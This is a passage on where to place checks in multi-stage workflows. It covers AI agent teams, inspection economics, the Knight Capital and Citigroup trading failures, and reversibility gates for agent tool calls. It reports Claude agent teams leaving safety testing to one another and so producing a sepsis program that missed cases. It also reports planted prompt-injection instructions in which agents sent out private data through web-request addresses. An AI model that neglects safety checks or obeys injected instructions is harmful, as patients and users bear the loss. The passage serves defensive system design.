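A chain can also contain capable checkers who each leave the checking to someone else. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between them.

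The teams' programs caught fewer cases, by 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, about 35 with two other recent models, and only 1 and 5 with the remaining two. On another task, a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a more capable model does not reliably make a team safer or more dangerous.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to one another. Agents in teams were less likely to test the assembled program on real data, discover that it harmed patients, or try to fix the harm once they had seen it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though they explained the recommender results less clearly. Another Claude model labelled the behaviours from the run records. It had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels.

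Reviews did not reliably solve the problem, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A coder could not finish a module without a reviewer's approval, but each approval covered only one module, and the harm appeared only in the assembled program. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety did not solve the problem either, and a group chat helped only with some models.

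Naming one coder as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any file, which raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an estimated 26 percentage points across the models. Adding a safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, increased the gain to 32 points and gave the most dependable results. The document alone raised the share by about 15 points, apparently by making the agents more cautious, since it did not lead them to test more.

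The safety lead ran on the same model as its teammates and worked towards the same goals, so it probably shared their blind spots. It fixed neglect, which is a different problem from shared error. The experiments also covered only Claude models. In the invoice chain, four checkers who each confirm one field may all do their jobs while the money goes to a criminal. The result suggests making one person or stage responsible for whether the right supplier receives the right sum, with the power to stop the payment at J3.

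### When expertise outweighs separation

Outside checkers usually know less about a system than the people who build it, and builders often raise this as an objection. The US Air Force told the National Academies' committee that the further checkers are from the developers, the later their findings arrive. Internal checkers already know the system, so they start faster and cost less. But they face pressure from their colleagues and may unknowingly approve a faulty group decision. The committee called for outside checkers who know the system or have enough related experience to learn it quickly.

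The best checker to add is the one that catches the most errors that the other checks miss, which may not be the one with the highest overall detection rate. A first check that misses 10% of 1,000 wrong invoices lets 100 through. An outsider who misses 20% of all errors, for reasons unrelated to the first checker's, would leave 20 of those 100. An expert colleague of the first checker misses only 5% of all errors, or 50 of the 1,000. If the expert's misses are unrelated to the first checker's, 5 errors get past both, but if they all fall among the first checker's 100, 50 do. The expert is the better choice as long as fewer than 20 of those 50 misses overlap with the first checker's.

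Hossain and colleagues' results fit this reasoning. They compared the three leading judges with a mixed panel of 11 on two tests. The mixed panel had far more independent evidence (3.8 effective votes against 1.4 on the first test). On the first test, the leading judges averaged 92% accuracy and the small open models 66%, and the three leading judges together beat the mixed panel by 93.3% to 91.5%. On the second test, the averages were 71% and 65%, and the mixed panel won by 71.3% to 68.0%. The mixed panel therefore won only where the leading judges' individual advantage was small, but this is weak evidence because the differences between the panels amount to about seven and ten items.

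Expertise should count for more than independence when an error takes knowledge to recognise and no outside record could expose it. Someone who knows packaging is best placed to judge whether a half-crushed delivery of boxes is worth the full $4,800, even if that person sits beside the buyer. Independence matters more for the bank account, because an outside record can expose the error. A new temporary clerk with the phone number from last year's contract is more likely to stop the forged invoice than the company's best invoice specialist with only the email to read.

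## Working out which junctions are worth checking

An independent check that is good at catching errors can still cost more than the errors it prevents. A reviewer at J1, between reading and matching, sees the same 1,000 invoices a month as a reviewer at J3, just before payment, but the two reviews can have very different values. A short formula estimates the value of each.

### The value of one check

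Suppose that a share q of the items reaching a junction are wrong. A check there has a detection rate d and a false alarm rate f, and costs c for each item it examines. A wrong item that gets through costs the company L, while one that the check catches costs r to repair. Each false alarm costs h, mostly in staff time and delay. The check can affect an item in four ways:

| Item | Result of the check | Share of all items | Effect compared with no check |
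|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Caught | q·d | Saves L − r |
| Wrong | Missed | q·(1 − d) | None |
| Correct | Stopped | (1 − q)·f | Costs h |
| Correct | Passed | (1 − q)·(1 − f) | None |

Multiplying each effect by its share, adding the results and subtracting c gives the average value of the check per item:

V = q·d·(L − r) − c − (1 − q)·f·h

In the invented company, 20 of every 1,000 invoices are wrong, so q is 2%. Suppose a check at J3 catches 75% of them, costs $1 per invoice, and stops 1% of correct invoices at $20 each. If a wrong payment costs $4,050 on average and a caught one costs $50 to put right, L − r is $4,000, and

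V = 0.02 × 0.75 × 4,000 − 1 − 0.98 × 0.01 × 20 = 60 − 1 − 0.196,

or about $58.80 per invoice. That is $58,800 a month. If the errors are misspelled addresses that cost only $40 more to fix later than now, the first term shrinks to $0.60 and the same check loses about $0.60 per invoice. It breaks even when L − r is about $80.

Solving for q gives the error rate above which a check is worth running:

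q* = (c + f·h) / (d·(L − r) + f·h)

With $4,000 at stake the threshold is 0.04%, or one wrong invoice in 2,500. With $40 at stake it is about 4%.

### What a second check adds

A second check receives only the invoices that the first one passed. The first check stops 15 of the 20 wrong invoices and passes about 975 invoices, 5 of them wrong, which is an error rate of about 0.5%. A second check with the same detection rate and costs is worth about $14.20 per invoice, provided its misses are independent of the first one's. A third would be worth $2.70. A fourth would lose about $0.20, even though each missed error still costs thousands of dollars.

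An exact copy of the first check is worth −$1 per invoice because it misses the same 5 errors and stops the same correct invoices, adding only its own cost. Singh and Pawar's second and third number-matching checks were nearly as redundant, together catching only about 6% of the planted errors that the first had missed. At that rate, two more checks at J3 would save about $1.25 per invoice and cost $2.

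### Inspect everything or nothing

Manufacturers have long faced the same decision about incoming parts. *Inspecting Supplier Material* (SPC for Excel, 2005) summarises a rule proposed by the statistician W. Edwards Deming. Let p be the share of incoming parts that are defective, k₁ the cost of inspecting one part, and k₂ the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad part. Under this rule, the manufacturer should inspect every part if p is greater than k₁/k₂, and none if it is smaller.

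This is the value formula with a perfect check, which catches every defect and raises no false alarms. The threshold then reduces to c/(L − r). The price of a replacement part drops out because the factory pays it whether it finds the defect early or late.

In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so testing every circuit would save money only if the defect rate was above a threshold of 1%. The rate was 0.015%, but the company tested them all, wasting nearly $18 on each 60-circuit television. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25 or correct a mistake later for $500. Checking every transaction was cheaper because the error rate was 0.1%, above the threshold of 0.05%.

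The rule is to check every item or none, because checking half brings half the gain or half the loss. But this holds only if the items look alike beforehand, and invoices often don't. Suppose 50 of the company's 1,000 invoices show a changed bank account, and 5 of those are frauds with $4,000 at stake in each. The other 950 contain 15 minor errors with $40 at stake in each. Checking gains about $299 per invoice in the first group and loses about $0.72 per invoice in the second, so the company should check every invoice with a changed account and none of the others.

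Deming's rule also requires a stable error rate. A faulty update to the reading software could push q from 1% to 20% overnight, and a company that had stopped checking would find out from its suppliers. SPC for Excel warns that "no inspection" still means sampling often enough to know the process is stable. Even a stable process may still need full inspection. Papadakis, a quality supervisor in manufacturing, applied the rule to several factory examples. Inspecting everything saved money where the rule called for it, but in several cases the process never improved enough for the factory to stop.

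More important for a payment chain, Deming's rule also assumes that the factory tests every finished product before it leaves, and that a bad part always makes the product fail. Skipping an early inspection then risks only a repair bill. A payables team that drops its check at J1 because of this rule needs an equally reliable test at J3, since without one a missed error costs the team the whole payment.

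*Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* (Deming, 1971), a keynote speech, called for quality assurance at intermediate steps as well as at the final test, because a worker who receives a faulty part will produce a faulty product however well they work. Deming also warned against treating a calculated optimum as final. In one case, the optimum was only 60 items a day per inspector, which would have required more inspectors than the company could find or house. The statistician instead suggested better supervision and changes to the physical conditions, after which the optimal workload trebled. A payables team can likewise change the inputs to the formula. If it uses a line of code instead of a clerk to compare account numbers, c falls from $1 to almost nothing, and many more junctions become worth checking.

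### Placing inspection stations along a line

Deming's rule covers one inspection at a time, but the value of each depends on the others. In *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, Lindsay and Bishop (1964) let both the location of inspections and the share of items inspected at each vary. They proved that the total cost of inspection and scrap is lowest at an extreme point of the possible plans, which greatly reduces the number a planner has to consider. In the simplest case, each station inspects everything or nothing, so there are 16 plans for four junctions and about a million for 20.

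Lindsay and Bishop used dynamic programming to find the cheapest plan without listing every possible plan. A planner starts at the last junction and finds the best decision for every error rate that might arrive there. The results give the cost of letting an error through the junction before it, so the planner can find the best decisions there in the same way, and so on back to the start of the line.

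The invoice chain shows why the order matters. Suppose the reading software causes 12 of the 20 wrong invoices. A check at J1 catches 90% of those, and each costs $5 to fix there. With the same running cost and false alarms as before, this check is worth about $42.50 per invoice if it is the only one. If J3 already has its check, three-quarters of the errors that escape J1 will cost $50 each to fix at J3, and the rest will cost the full $4,050. The average cost of an escaped error falls from $4,050 to $1,050, and the value of the J1 check falls to about $10 per invoice. The J1 check is still worth running, but a company that valued each check separately would count much of the same saving twice.

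Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* covers lines with limited inspection capacity and treats the plan as a route through the line, so the cheapest route gives the best set of stations. *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* allows for inspectors who make mistakes. Conditions at each stage usually divide into a range where inspection is worthwhile and a range where it isn't, as with the threshold q*, but the paper found exceptions. A single cut-off error rate is therefore a good first estimate, but a chain with several imperfect checks needs the full calculation.

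### The argument for checking at the end

Network engineers developed a strong argument against relying on checks at intermediate steps. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) considered a program that copies a file from one computer's disk to another's. Damage can occur while the first computer reads its disk, while software copies the data, while the network carries it, or while the second computer writes the file. Error checks inside the network can catch only the damage that occurs there.

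The program therefore needs a check that covers the whole transfer. The second computer reads the finished copy back from its disk and calculates a checksum, a short number derived from the file's contents. It sends the checksum to the first computer, which compares it with the original file's checksum. The program declares the transfer complete only if the two match, and otherwise starts again.

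Saltzer and his co-authors had seen errors go undetected on a network at MIT that lacked such a check. The network verified data on every hop between its gateways, the computers that linked local networks, and programmers assumed that this made transfers reliable. The checks on each hop worked as designed, but none covered the data while it sat inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time it corrupted source files of an operating system. The owners had to compare the files with old printed listings by hand.

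Once the end check exists, earlier checks no longer determine whether the final copy is right, but they can save a lot of time. On a network that loses one message in 100, a file of 500 messages arrives complete less than 1% of the time. A program that checked only at the end would have to send the whole file about 150 times on average. If checks along the way cut the loss to one message in 10,000, the file arrives complete on the first attempt 95% of the time. Saltzer and colleagues therefore weigh the performance gained from early checking against the resources it uses.

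Moors, in *A critical review of “End-to-end arguments in system design”*, objects that even the endpoint cannot verify a file completely. A checksum is much shorter than the file, so a damaged file can, with low probability, produce the right one. Moors adds that most programs skip the full end-to-end check because reading the file back adds disk work, and errors inside the receiving computer are so rare that programmers trust it. In the value formula, c is too high for such a small q. Some network bridges adjust to a changing q by forwarding data immediately while errors are rare and holding each frame of data for checking when the error rate rises.

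The argument also depends on choosing the right ends. In the invoice chain, the check has to start from what the company ordered and received and from the account that the supplier really uses, not from the emailed invoice, because a forged email can pass through every stage unchanged. The other end is the supplier's bank account. At J4, a report that the payment went out doesn't show that the right supplier received it. Saltzer and colleagues describe a similar problem in the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. It confirmed that each message had arrived, which was of little use to programs that needed to know whether the receiving computer had acted on the message.

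Errors in file copying are also unusually easy to catch and fix, because the original stays on the first disk. A program can compare the two versions exactly, and a failed attempt only wastes time. A company that checks a payment after sending it can't retry in the same way.

### Which stages of an AI workflow are most vulnerable

Ro and colleagues used fault injection to study where to place checks in AI workflows. Their system, Sherlock, represents a workflow as a graph in which each node is a subtask performed by a language model that may also use tools. They ran a workflow normally and recorded its answer. They then introduced a fault at one node, reran everything after it, and measured how much the accuracy of the final answer changed. They defined the node's vulnerability as the average change over many faults.

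The researchers used three types of fault, in proportions based on an earlier study of real failures in multi-agent systems. In 53% of cases they replaced a node's output with a faulty one, in 29% they altered its instructions, and in 19% they removed some or all of the information from earlier nodes. They turned off the models' random variation so that it would not be mistaken for an effect of the faults. The experiment covered more than 100 workflow graphs and 15,000 recorded runs, on tasks in reasoning, mathematics and programming.

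Faults in the last node did the most damage, because no later node could correct them. Faults in the first node were the next most damaging, because misreading the task at the start could cause errors in every node that followed. Later nodes often corrected mistakes made in the middle. Among the middle nodes, those that combined many inputs were more vulnerable. The number of nodes that received a node's output made little difference.

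With a budget for k checks, Sherlock places checks at the last node, then the first, then the intermediate nodes in order of how many inputs they combine, until the budget runs out. For the same budget and method of choosing checkers, this placement produced more accurate answers than spacing the checks evenly or placing them at random.

The full system raised accuracy by an average of 18.3% compared with no checking. That figure reflects Sherlock's choice of checker for each node as well as where it placed the checks. The researchers also derived the rule from faults in two of the three sets of tasks they tested it on, so the results only partly show how well it works on new tasks.

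The models were small as well. The main one, Llama-3.1-8B, has 8 billion parameters, which are the numbers a model adjusts during training. A 7-billion-parameter model provided second answers, another 8-billion-parameter model judged them, and a 70-billion-parameter model criticised the work in the most expensive type of check. Small models make more mistakes, so there are more for checks to catch. With today's much stronger models, q would often be lower and each check would add less. Some of the improvement may also have come from the larger model being more capable, and the company could get that benefit by using the larger model for the task itself.

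The vulnerability scores measure the damage if a fault occurs, not how often one occurs, so a last node that almost never fails still ranks first. The score is closer to L than to q·L, and a designer has to multiply it by each node's error rate before comparing nodes. The last node's top rank also follows partly from the method, since replacing that node's output with a wrong one replaces the final answer.

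Sherlock chooses among types of checker with a formula much like V: the gain in accuracy minus the cost multiplied by a factor λ, which represents how the user weighs cost against accuracy. The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, which suits exam-like questions better than the work of a payables department.

Sherlock's checkers could also rewrite an answer, which adds a risk that the value formula only partly captures. On a tool-use test, the unchecked model was right 65.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to 39.7% when the judging model combined several answers into a new one, but rose to 71.4% when it selected one of the existing answers. A false alarm that replaces a correct output with a wrong one can cost as much as a missed error, so h may be closer to $4,000 than to $20.

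### When to check early and when to check late

Singh and Pawar recommend spending on the first handover before any other. Ro and colleagues prioritize the last node, and Saltzer and colleagues hold that only the end check can guarantee the result. Knowing the source evidence, the power to block and the location of the harm resolves much of this disagreement.

A late check can catch errors from every earlier stage, but only if it can still compare the result with the source evidence. The J3 check catches 75% of all 20 errors, which it might do by reopening the email, the purchase order and the delivery note. It is worth $58.80 per invoice, compared with $42.50 for the check at J1, so J3 is the better place for a single check. If the reviewer at J3 sees only the approval record and catches 30%, the value falls to about $22.80 and J1 becomes the better place. Detection rates fall along a chain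 partly because later reviewers see less of the source evidence.

Carrying the original documents forward can therefore be as useful as adding an early check. But some evidence does not last. Once the warehouse has unpacked the delivery and thrown away the damaged boxes, no reviewer at J3 can count them, so the company has to check the delivery when it arrives, or at least photograph it. Singh and Pawar similarly recommend checking just before any step that makes a claim harder to verify. They also recommend checks where the outputs of parallel agents merge, which agrees with Ro and colleagues' finding about nodes with many inputs. Finally, they would check before an agent writes to lasting memory, because every later agent that reads the entry can inherit any error in it. In the invoice chain, the supplier's record is this kind of memory.

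Much of the gap between the two AI experiments comes from whether the checks could block errors. Singh and Pawar's end check could only record them, whereas Sherlock's checkers could revise the last node's answer. The file-copying program could start again if its check failed. A late check that can only record errors saves nothing, however many it detects, so its value in the formula is −c.

Which check counts as the last depends on where the harm occurs, because the check has to come before the commit point. In Ro and colleagues' tests and in file copying, the result does no harm until the end of the process. In the invoice chain, the main harm occurs at J3, one stage before the end. A designer who applied Sherlock's rule mechanically would put the first check on the updated supplier record, after the money had gone. If a chain has several commit points, the designer needs to consider each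 one separately.

For the invoice chain, these considerations favour a blocking check at J3 with access to the source documents. With the earlier numbers, a second check at J1 adds about $10 per invoice and also keeps the later stages from working on bad data. A check at J2 has to find errors that the other two would miss, so it probably won't pay for itself unless it is very cheap.

### What the formula leaves out

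The value formula uses average losses, which can understate the danger of a rare catastrophe. Suppose one invoice in 100,000 leads to a loss of $5 million, perhaps because a criminal redirects the payment for a new factory. That adds $50 to the expected loss on every invoice, so a $1 check that catches 75% of such cases is worth running for them alone. But at 1,000 invoices a month, the company has about a 70% chance of seeing no such case in three years, so it would probably estimate the loss as zero from its records. Even an accurate average may be a poor guide, because the formula treats a 1% chance of losing $5 million as equal to a certain loss of $50,000, and a small company might survive losing $50,000 but not $5 million.

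Companies often don't know q either. If a reviewer finds no errors in 1,000 invoices, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. With $4,000 at stake, the threshold for checking is 0.04%, and it would take about 7,500 error-free invoices to show that the rate is below that. Sometimes the records don't allow any estimate. Deming described a computerised plant that recorded how many defective items each worker had made but not how many items in total, so nobody could calculate an error rate. Fraud is even harder to estimate, because criminals who learn that the company doesn't check invoices under $5,000 can send invoices for $4,800.

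Final results may not show which stage is causing the errors, even when there are many of them. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, analyses chains in which each stage blurs the difference between good and bad earlier work. If at most a share η of that statistical difference survives each stage, then n finished cases can reveal a fault at most about

ln(n·Δ²) / ln(1/η)

stages back, where Δ² measures how different the faulty stage's output is to begin with. With η = 0.5 and Δ² = 0.2, the company's 1,000 monthly invoices reach back between seven and eight stages. That is enough for the invoice chain, but not for an agent that makes 40 tool calls in a row. Twice as many invoices would add only one stage.

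Results from intermediate checkpoints solve this problem because they let a fault be traced from a nearer point. Emadi proves that even spacing is best when every stage blurs the difference equally. When some stages blur it more, the checkpoints should be closer together around those stages. In a simulation of 20 equal stages with three checkpoints, even spacing gave a worst-case error 40 to 47% lower than the other arrangements tested. This is compatible with even spacing performing poorly against Sherlock's rule, because Ro and colleagues wanted to prevent wrong answers, while Emadi's checkpoints are for learning where errors come from. Emadi's checkpoints can therefore examine a sample of items without delaying any.

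V can change sign depending on whose losses it includes. Deming said that nobody can calculate the cost of a defective item once it reaches the market. That cost is even easier to overlook when someone else pays it. If the invented company underpays its supplier by $500 and the supplier doesn't notice, the company gains $500, so it has no reason to look for such errors if it counts only its own losses.

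Suppose a benefits agency wrongly bills 2% of the people it writes to for debts of $1,200. One wrongly billed person in ten complains, and each complaint costs the agency $50, so a wrong notice costs it $5 on average. With the earlier detection rate and costs, and ignoring repairs, checking every notice would lose the agency about $1.12 per notice. If the calculation includes the $1,200 taken from each wrongly billed person, the same check is worth about $16.90 per notice.

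## The last check before an action that cannot be undone

A blocking check matters most just before the commit point. For a stockbroker, that point is the moment an order reaches an exchange. Once the exchange matches a buy order with somebody else's sell order, the broker owns the shares and can only sell them at whatever price the market then offers. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, which accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, lacked an adequate check at this point and lost more than $460 million as a result.

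### How 212 orders became four million trades

Knight sent orders to exchanges through a program called SMARS, which split each customer's order (the parent order) into smaller child orders and sent them wherever shares were available. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an enforcement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, SMARS still contained code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter that added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg would still work.

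In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could join a trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once activated Power Peg. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight SMARS servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the missed server.

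At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight's staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer counted the shares already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but didn't pass that information to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

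Knight's staff looked for the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still held the old code, so parent orders arriving there started Power Peg too.

### The comparison that Knight did not make

Knight had checks against erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that filled some orders internally, but all of them came before SMARS. The 212 parent orders were genuine, so even a perfect check at any of those points would have passed them.

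The SEC gives an example of what was missing: a comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with the orders that had entered it. A simple version needs three numbers for each parent order. Q is the number of shares the customer asked for, F is the number already traded, and O is the number in child orders still waiting at exchanges. The gate lets SMARS send another child order of s shares only if

F + O + s ≤ Q.

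If a customer wants 500 shares, of which 300 have traded and 100 are waiting, SMARS can send an order for at most 100 more. After the 500th share, the gate blocks any further order, whichever piece of code produced it. On 1 August, it would have blocked the first surplus child order for each of the 212 parent orders.

The count has to run outside the code it checks. Power Peg had a similar counter inside its own code, and Knight accidentally disabled it while rearranging that code.

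The SEC also lists simpler precautions that could have prevented the failure, including a second look at the installation, a procedure for monitoring the emails, and a retest in 2005. Each addresses one mistake in this sequence, whereas the comparison at the exit would catch any fault that makes the router trade too many shares, including faults nobody has thought of. Knight had already fixed one problem too narrowly. In October 2011, a trading desk accidentally used leftover test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

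A limit on the firm's total exposure would have been a useful second gate. The surplus trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. Its main monitoring program showed positions only after the trades happened and did not display the limits, so anyone watching had to know them already. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened but couldn't quickly tell where the trades were coming from.

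### What a broker must test, and who controls the test

US brokers were already supposed to have such gates under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the SEC (2010) had adopted almost two years earlier. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule.

The rule requires automated tests before an order enters the market. The broker's software must reject an order that would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, that has a price or size out of range, or that looks like a duplicate. Other tests cover legal requirements that a broker can meet only before the order is entered, such as not trading a stock during a halt.

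These tests catch different errors, so one cannot replace another. The SEC gives the example of someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 and instead enters 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a limit on order value would miss the mistake, but a comparison with the current share price would catch it.

Credit and capital limits have to count the orders a broker sends, including those that have not yet led to trades. One commenter on the draft rule wanted to count only completed trades. In the SEC's example, a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and after two minutes it has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A limit on completed trades might not stop the program until far too many orders were already waiting at the exchange. Some trading strategies normally complete only a small share of their orders, so brokers may count those orders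 at a discount, provided they keep checking that the discount is accurate.

The SEC also explains how to divide one limit between several exits. A broker that gives a customer $1 million of credit across five exchanges can set a limit of $200,000 at each, but unused credit at one exchange doesn't allow it to raise the limit at another. Five payment agents that share a daily budget likewise need either a fixed share each or one counter that every payment must pass through.

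The broker must have direct and exclusive control of the tests. Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier, with no filter or with only the customer's assurance that one existed. The broker was legally responsible for those orders. The SEC argued that a customer who controlled the tests would be "policing itself". A broker may buy the software from a company that is independent of the customer, but only the broker's staff may adjust the limits. A broker may also assign some of the legal tests, by written contract, to another registered broker that knows the end customer better. It may not assign the financial limits or the tests for erroneous orders.

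The equivalent requirement in an agent chain is that the agent requesting a payment cannot change the payment limit, the list of approved accounts or the code that checks the payment against them. Firms can also give up control for convenience. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes firms that let a trading venue set their financial limits without involving them. It also found firms that excluded certain types of order from their price checks. Similarly, Knight's price cap did not apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened.

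Although a rule required controls, Knight's compliance staff only listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. A better review would have started at the point where orders leave the firm and worked out what could get through. The SEC had estimated that setting up the required systems would cost about 1,400 brokers $114 million in total, a quarter of what Knight alone lost in one morning.

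### Warnings that a trader could dismiss

The comparison at the exit would not help if the parent order itself were wrong, as it was at Citigroup in London on 2 May 2022. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of shares but typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollar value. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

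The trader did check the total, in a field that multiplies the number of units by their price. But the price feed was unavailable, so the software used −1 as the price, and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. The check added no independent evidence because the field only repeated the trader's own input with a minus sign. The missing feed also weakened a warning about the size of the whole basket, whose text stated that the value could not be found.

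Citigroup's order system had both hard and soft gates, which the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) calls blocks. A single pop-up listed 711 warnings, 65 of them from hard blocks, and only 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the soft warnings without reading the full list.

| Control | What happened | Value stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Soft blocks in the order system | The trader overrode them all | None |
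| Hard blocks in the order system | They cancelled 58 orders | $248 billion |
| Final confirmation, showing about $196 billion | The trader clicked "OK" | None |
| Entry controls in the trading system | They rejected 7 orders | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | They paused 242 orders | $163 billion |

The trader cancelled the rest of the order about 14 minutes after entering it. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European stocks had fallen by just over 4% from its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

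The controls that the trader could dismiss stopped nothing, but the hard blocks were not enough either. They limited each stock to $2 billion, so a basket of 349 stocks could in theory reach $698 billion without breaking the limit on value. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the value of the whole basket since 2013, and by 2022 that limit was $4 billion. London had only a soft one. The FCA concluded that a hard limit on the basket would have cancelled the entire order. Citigroup added this limit 11 days after the error and also cut the limit for each stock to $250 million.

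A test that followed a mistaken order through the whole chain could have exposed the gap. The PRA found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time but had never tested the flow of trades across them.

Hard gates will sometimes stop a legitimate order. A company therefore needs someone other than the trader or agent to review blocked actions and release the legitimate ones. If staff can only get past the gate by switching it off, they may do so under pressure, leaving other actions unchecked.

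### Sorting agent actions by whether someone can undo them

A broker can put every order through the same gate because each one ends in a trade. But an agent may look up an invoice, edit a record and send money within a minute, and holding all three actions for approval would be very slow. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes by how far the agent's operator could recover from a mistake. The examples in the last column apply the paper's criteria to the invoice chain.

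| Class | Criterion | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act | Look up a purchase order |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state can be restored exactly | Act, then notify | Correct the amount in a private draft |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | Book a delivery with a fixed cancellation fee |
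| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Change who may approve payments |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the result | Never act without authorisation | Email one supplier's prices to another |

R1 has three conditions. A full record of the earlier state must exist. The agent, or whoever it acts for, must already have the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Suppose the agent puts the wrong bank account number into a supplier's record. If the system keeps the old number and the agent can edit the field, the mistake is restorable. It stops being restorable when a payment goes to the wrong account, even though the old number is still on file.

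A call's class depends on its details as well as on the tool. The same email tool can save a private draft or send a message to a stranger. Waghmare and Sufi classify each call by its most serious effect, and they treat any tool their system doesn't recognise as R4 unless a trusted description supports a lower class.

An action's reversibility does not determine how much harm it can do. An email confirming the wrong delivery time is irreversible, but the only harm may be an extra telephone call, whereas a reversible edit to a hospital's medication list could hurt someone before anybody corrects it. The suggested policy is therefore too strict for some R4 actions and too lenient for some R1 actions. A designer should also consider L, the term in the value formula for the loss from a missed error. The case for a hard gate is strongest when L is large and nobody can reduce it afterwards.

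The labels are uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help classify 536 tools that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other software. They labelled 333 as having no effect and 115 as irreversible. Sufi then rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and agreed with the original label for only 75 of them, rating 67 as more serious. The sample included all 31 tools labelled R1 (exactly restorable), but Sufi gave only two tools that rating. Companies should therefore be slow to believe that an action is exactly restorable.

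The descriptions supplied with tools are not a reliable guide to whether an action can be undone. MCP lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only or destructive, but under the standard, users should not trust these hints unless they trust the source. The hints also cannot mark an action as compensable. Among 481 tools with comparable hints, the class implied by the hint differed from Waghmare and Sufi's label for 118. In 20 cases, the hint would have let through a call that their label would have held for approval.

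### More attacks caught, but no fewer interruptions

Waghmare and Sufi examined how such a gate might perform by working out which calls it would have held for approval in 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions in material that the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of those 949 runs, and the researchers could link the success to a particular call in 29 of the 47.

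The researchers' gate would have held the harmful call in all 29 cases. A simple read/write rule, which lets an agent read anything but makes it ask before changing anything, would have held 18. The other 11 cases all involved requests for web pages. Such a request looks like reading, but an agent can use it to send private data to the server by putting the data in the address. Once an agent had read any data in a session, the gate therefore treated every call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination was on an approved list. When the researchers counted web requests as ordinary reading, the gate would have held only 18 of the calls.

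The figure of 29 out of 29 leaves out the 18 successful attacks that the researchers couldn't link to one call. They also didn't rerun the agents with the gate in place, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent would try after a refusal.

Sorting actions by reversibility did not reduce the number of approval requests, although the researchers had hoped it would. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, their gate would have triggered 1,904 requests and the read/write rule 1,895. Either one would require approval for about 22% of all calls, which is a lot if people tend to approve repeated requests without reading them. Only 119 of the 770 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a request. The list of approved destinations was empty in this test, and filling it might lower these numbers.

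### Refusing whatever cannot be undone

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, tested a stricter policy, in which software refuses any change that it doesn't know how to reverse. For each type of task, a person first writes down which tool undoes which, under what conditions and with what loss. When an agent proposes a call, the software looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse it and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse can score 1, a step that recovers only part of the loss scores less, and an irreversible one scores 0. The score of the sequence π is that of its weakest step u:

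φ(π) = min φ(u).

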